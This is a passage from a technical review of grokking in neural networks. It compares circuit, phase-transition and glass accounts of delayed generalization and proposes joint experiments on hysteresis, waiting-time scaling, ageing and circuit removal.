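### An order parameter from the circuit

The circuit account identifies the computation that replaces memorization. It doesn't require the replacement to be first-order, continuous or smooth, so it doesn't conflict with the other accounts on that question. It can also supply a quantity to measure when applying them.

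Rubin and colleagues identify the non-zero minima of their action with the cosine weights in Gromov's solution. At such a minimum, a neuron's weight for input number a is

2√Φ cos(2πka/p + α),

where k is the frequency, α is a shift and Φ is the order parameter. The weights for the second number follow a wave with the same frequency and amplitude but its own shift, β. In the solved example, the two minima are equally deep when Φ ≈ 173 at the non-zero one, which gives an amplitude of about 26. The weights of an unspecialized neuron have a typical size of 1. The large amplitude depends on the special weight penalty in that model.

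The match covers only the input weights. Gromov's solution also requires the shift of the output weight to equal α + β. The first-order calculation averages over the output weights, so this condition disappears and α and β stay free. The calculation therefore cannot confirm that the output weights complete the circuit.

The wave amplitude of each neuron is a good candidate for a shared order parameter because it has a meaning in both accounts and is distinct from the test accuracy they are meant to explain. On modular addition, researchers could record it alongside the head–tail contrast of Bi and colleagues. Measuring only the dominant frequency would not be enough, because Swaroop could recover frequencies and shifts from networks that had not yet generalized.

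Finding two groups of amplitudes at the end of training would not prove that there is a barrier, because a smooth process can also leave a few strong neurons among many weak ones if large waves grow faster than small ones, as in the networks that Merrill and colleagues studied. A better test would be to give a neuron a wave of a chosen amplitude and see whether the wave grows or shrinks. In the solved example, the top of the barrier lies at Φ ≈ 58, or an amplitude of about 15, so with the error held fixed, a wave of amplitude 10 should shrink and one of amplitude 20 should grow. Without a barrier, even a small wave in the right direction should grow.

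### Levels of description or rival explanations

The accounts could all be correct if they answer different questions. Silica, for example, has a known crystal structure, a first-order melting transition and a glassy state that forms when it cools too quickly to crystallize. In a network, the circuit would correspond to the crystal structure, and the free energy would determine which solution is more probable. The glass account would explain why training takes so long to reach that solution.

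Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sparse generalizing circuit has higher entropy because it leaves more weights free to vary. If so, circuit efficiency and entropy are related explanations of why the network ends up with the generalizing solution. Zhang and colleagues also compare fast cooling to a fast-learning decoder, to which Liu and colleagues attributed the delay in generalization.

But the accounts conflict when they explain the delay in the same network. Without noise, a network behind a barrier would never generalize, but one that drifts downhill would. Zhang and colleagues deny that there is a barrier, and Bi and colleagues argue that a finite-size transition fits their shared crossings better than a general slowdown does. Ersoy and Wiesner raise the possibility that "grokking" covers several mechanisms that only look alike.

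*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) studies networks that learn two or three tasks together. It describes the memorizing state as a saddle, a point from which the loss falls in at least one direction, so no barrier surrounds it on all sides. With weight decays of 0.2 to 0.3, the most negative curvature was about −15 and the networks grokked. Without weight decay, it was about −50, but the networks never grokked. A downhill direction is therefore not enough for generalization, and weight decay must also contribute.

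The accounts seem largely compatible in how they describe the solutions, but not in how they explain the delay. Several causes can still act in one network. For example, weight decay might drive a slow drift that lowers a barrier until noise can carry the network across it.

### A common experiment

The most useful system for a joint test is the network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, because Gromov gives its circuit and Rubin and colleagues give its free energy. It should be trained on part of the addition table with ordinary weight decay. Repeating the experiment with the penalty from the first-order theory would show how much the choice of penalty matters, and repeating it with a one-layer transformer would connect the results to the glass account.

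Each network should be trained in three ways: on the whole training set without noise, on small batches, and with Langevin noise. The sizes should follow both paths described above, one with fixed N and one with N ∝ p⁴. Each setting needs many seeds and several random training sets. In the table, "paper" marks a prediction stated or tested in a study of that account, and "inferred" marks one that follows from the account but has not been stated by its proponents.

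| Test | First-order transition | Critical point | Circuit growth with weight decay | Glass relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions near the threshold | two groups of neurons (paper); one group of seeds (inferred) | one group of seeds, with large fluctuations (inferred) | frequencies differ between seeds (paper); no separate groups needed (inferred) | spread depends on how fast the loss fell (inferred) |
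| Raising and lowering weight decay or data | lasting hysteresis (paper for weight decay, inferred for data) | no hysteresis if changes are slow enough (inferred) | generalization disappears with too few data (paper); lasting hysteresis only if there is a barrier (inferred) | result depends on the rate of change (inferred) |
| Waiting time as size grows | exponential (inferred) | power law (inferred) | logarithmic or nearly constant (inferred) | no single law (inferred) |
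| Ageing before generalization | none once the network has settled (inferred) | slow near the threshold, but eventually stops (inferred) | only what shrinking weights produce (inferred) | continues until the network approaches equilibrium (inferred) |
| Removing faint waves during the delay | remaining wait hardly changes (inferred) | waves regrow more slowly near the threshold (inferred) | much of the delay starts again (inferred) | effect depends on earlier training (inferred) |

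A full histogram is needed to show how outcomes are distributed across networks, because a success rate can hide intermediate results. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, 20% of the networks trained without weight decay learned addition modulo 10, and the best test accuracy averaged 42% across all networks in that group. Even if every successful network reached 100%, the others must have averaged at least 27%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

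### Looking for hysteresis

Some evidence already suggests that the outcome depends on a network's history. Varma and colleagues report that a newly trained network reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had first learned the whole table kept a similar accuracy with 800 to 1,000. They conclude that a single critical dataset size is too simple, because initialization and training affect which circuits a network learns.

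This looks like hysteresis, but slow forgetting could produce the same gap between the two thresholds. To distinguish them, one could compare two groups of networks on one small dataset, as suggested earlier, or gradually remove examples and then add them back, repeating the cycle at several speeds. When the changes are slow, only a barrier should keep the thresholds apart.

Weight decay allows a similar test, and Ersoy and Wiesner's equations give a specific prediction for it. In their three-layer linear network, the learned and unlearned states of a feature with strength s have equal loss at a weight decay of (s/2)^(4/3). The learned state disappears at 3(s/4)^(4/3), which is about 19% higher. The unlearned state remains a local minimum at every positive weight decay.

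For the weaker feature, s = 0.8, these values are about 0.29 and 0.35. The main trapping experiment used a weight decay of 0.32, where the unlearned state has the lower loss according to the formulas, although the paper describes the learned state as the global minimum. The measured learned feature disappeared at 0.36, close to the predicted 0.35, so a different scale for weight decay does not seem to explain the discrepancy. Repeating the experiment below 0.29, starting from both states, would more clearly test escape to a better solution.

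### How the waiting time grows

The growth of the delay with system size could separate the mechanisms, but only over a wide enough range. Suppose that the wait is 1,000 steps at size 50 and follows one of three laws:

| Size | Exponential, e^(0.03 × size) | Power law, size² | Logarithm of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 90,000 | 16,000 | 1,400 |
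| 400 | 36 million | 64,000 | 1,500 |

The exponential and the power law are almost the same at size 100 but differ by a factor of more than 500 at size 400. The comparison also has to keep the distance from the threshold fixed, because moving closer to the threshold can lengthen the delay at any size.

If the barrier grows in proportion to the system, as it does in the action of Rubin and colleagues, the wait should grow exponentially with system size. In their modular example, the barrier rises by about 26 for every unit of p, so a measurable wait would require settings with a much lower barrier. Near a continuous transition, one would usually expect a power law. Glass does not imply one particular law. *Comparing Dynamics* notes that in a standard model of glass, ageing can persist on timescales that do not diverge with system size.

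*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a law like that of *Omnigrok*, in which the time that the weights need to shrink sets the delay. The delay is proportional to

ln(V_mem/V_post)/γ,

where V_mem and V_post measure the size of the weights at memorization and after generalization, and γ is weight decay. If V_mem/V_post grows as a power of p, the delay grows only as log p. If the ratio stays constant, so does the delay.

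Its experiments with p = 97 partly support the law. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 shortened the time to grok from 12,700 to 2,100, a factor of six, but under a pure 1/γ law it would have been ten. Dividing the delay by the predicted dependence should give a constant, but the result fell from 625 to 434. At a weight decay of 2, only three of ten networks grokked, after an average of about 43,700. The size of their weights had hardly changed, so shrinking weights cannot explain that delay.

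The variation between seeds also counts against a single random escape over a barrier in these networks. The chance of such an escape in the next step would not depend on how long the network had already waited, so the standard deviation of the waiting times would equal their mean. The quoted errors are only 10–18% of the mean at weight decays from 0.1 to 1. Even if they are standard errors for ten seeds, the standard deviations would be 31–56% of the mean. This does not rule out many neurons crossing separate barriers, because their random waits would partly average out.

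Changing the learning rate can distinguish noisy escape from drift, and it takes less compute than changing the size. For the noisy escape that Ersoy and Wiesner describe, halving the learning rate makes the wait about 150 times as long if the barrier is five times the effective temperature. A drift driven by weight decay would take only about twice as many steps. Ersoy and Wiesner also predict longer delays in deeper networks, and up to one stage of grokking for each feature the network can learn.

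### Ageing and removal of the circuit

Measuring ageing could distinguish a glass, whose movement keeps slowing, from a network trapped in a metastable state, which should settle quickly. The measurement has to stop before test accuracy rises, so that it covers only the delay before generalization.

Training noise can also weaken over time and make a network appear to age. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) corrects for this by dividing the weights' movement by the strength of the noise at that time. It reports ageing like that of spin glasses (magnets with disordered interactions) for waiting times from 80 to 1,280. A grokking experiment should use the same correction and also subtract the steady shrinkage from weight decay. Any remaining slowdown would be better evidence of glassy behaviour.

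Nanda and colleagues found that removing the circuit after grokking lowers test accuracy, but this is consistent with every account. Removing the faint waves halfway through the delay would better distinguish the accounts. If the circuit has been growing throughout, the network should lose much of its progress and need almost a full delay to recover. If grokking depends on a random escape, removing the waves should hardly change the remaining delay. The control would be to remove random components of the same size from other networks. Saved checkpoints from existing runs would be enough to start this test.
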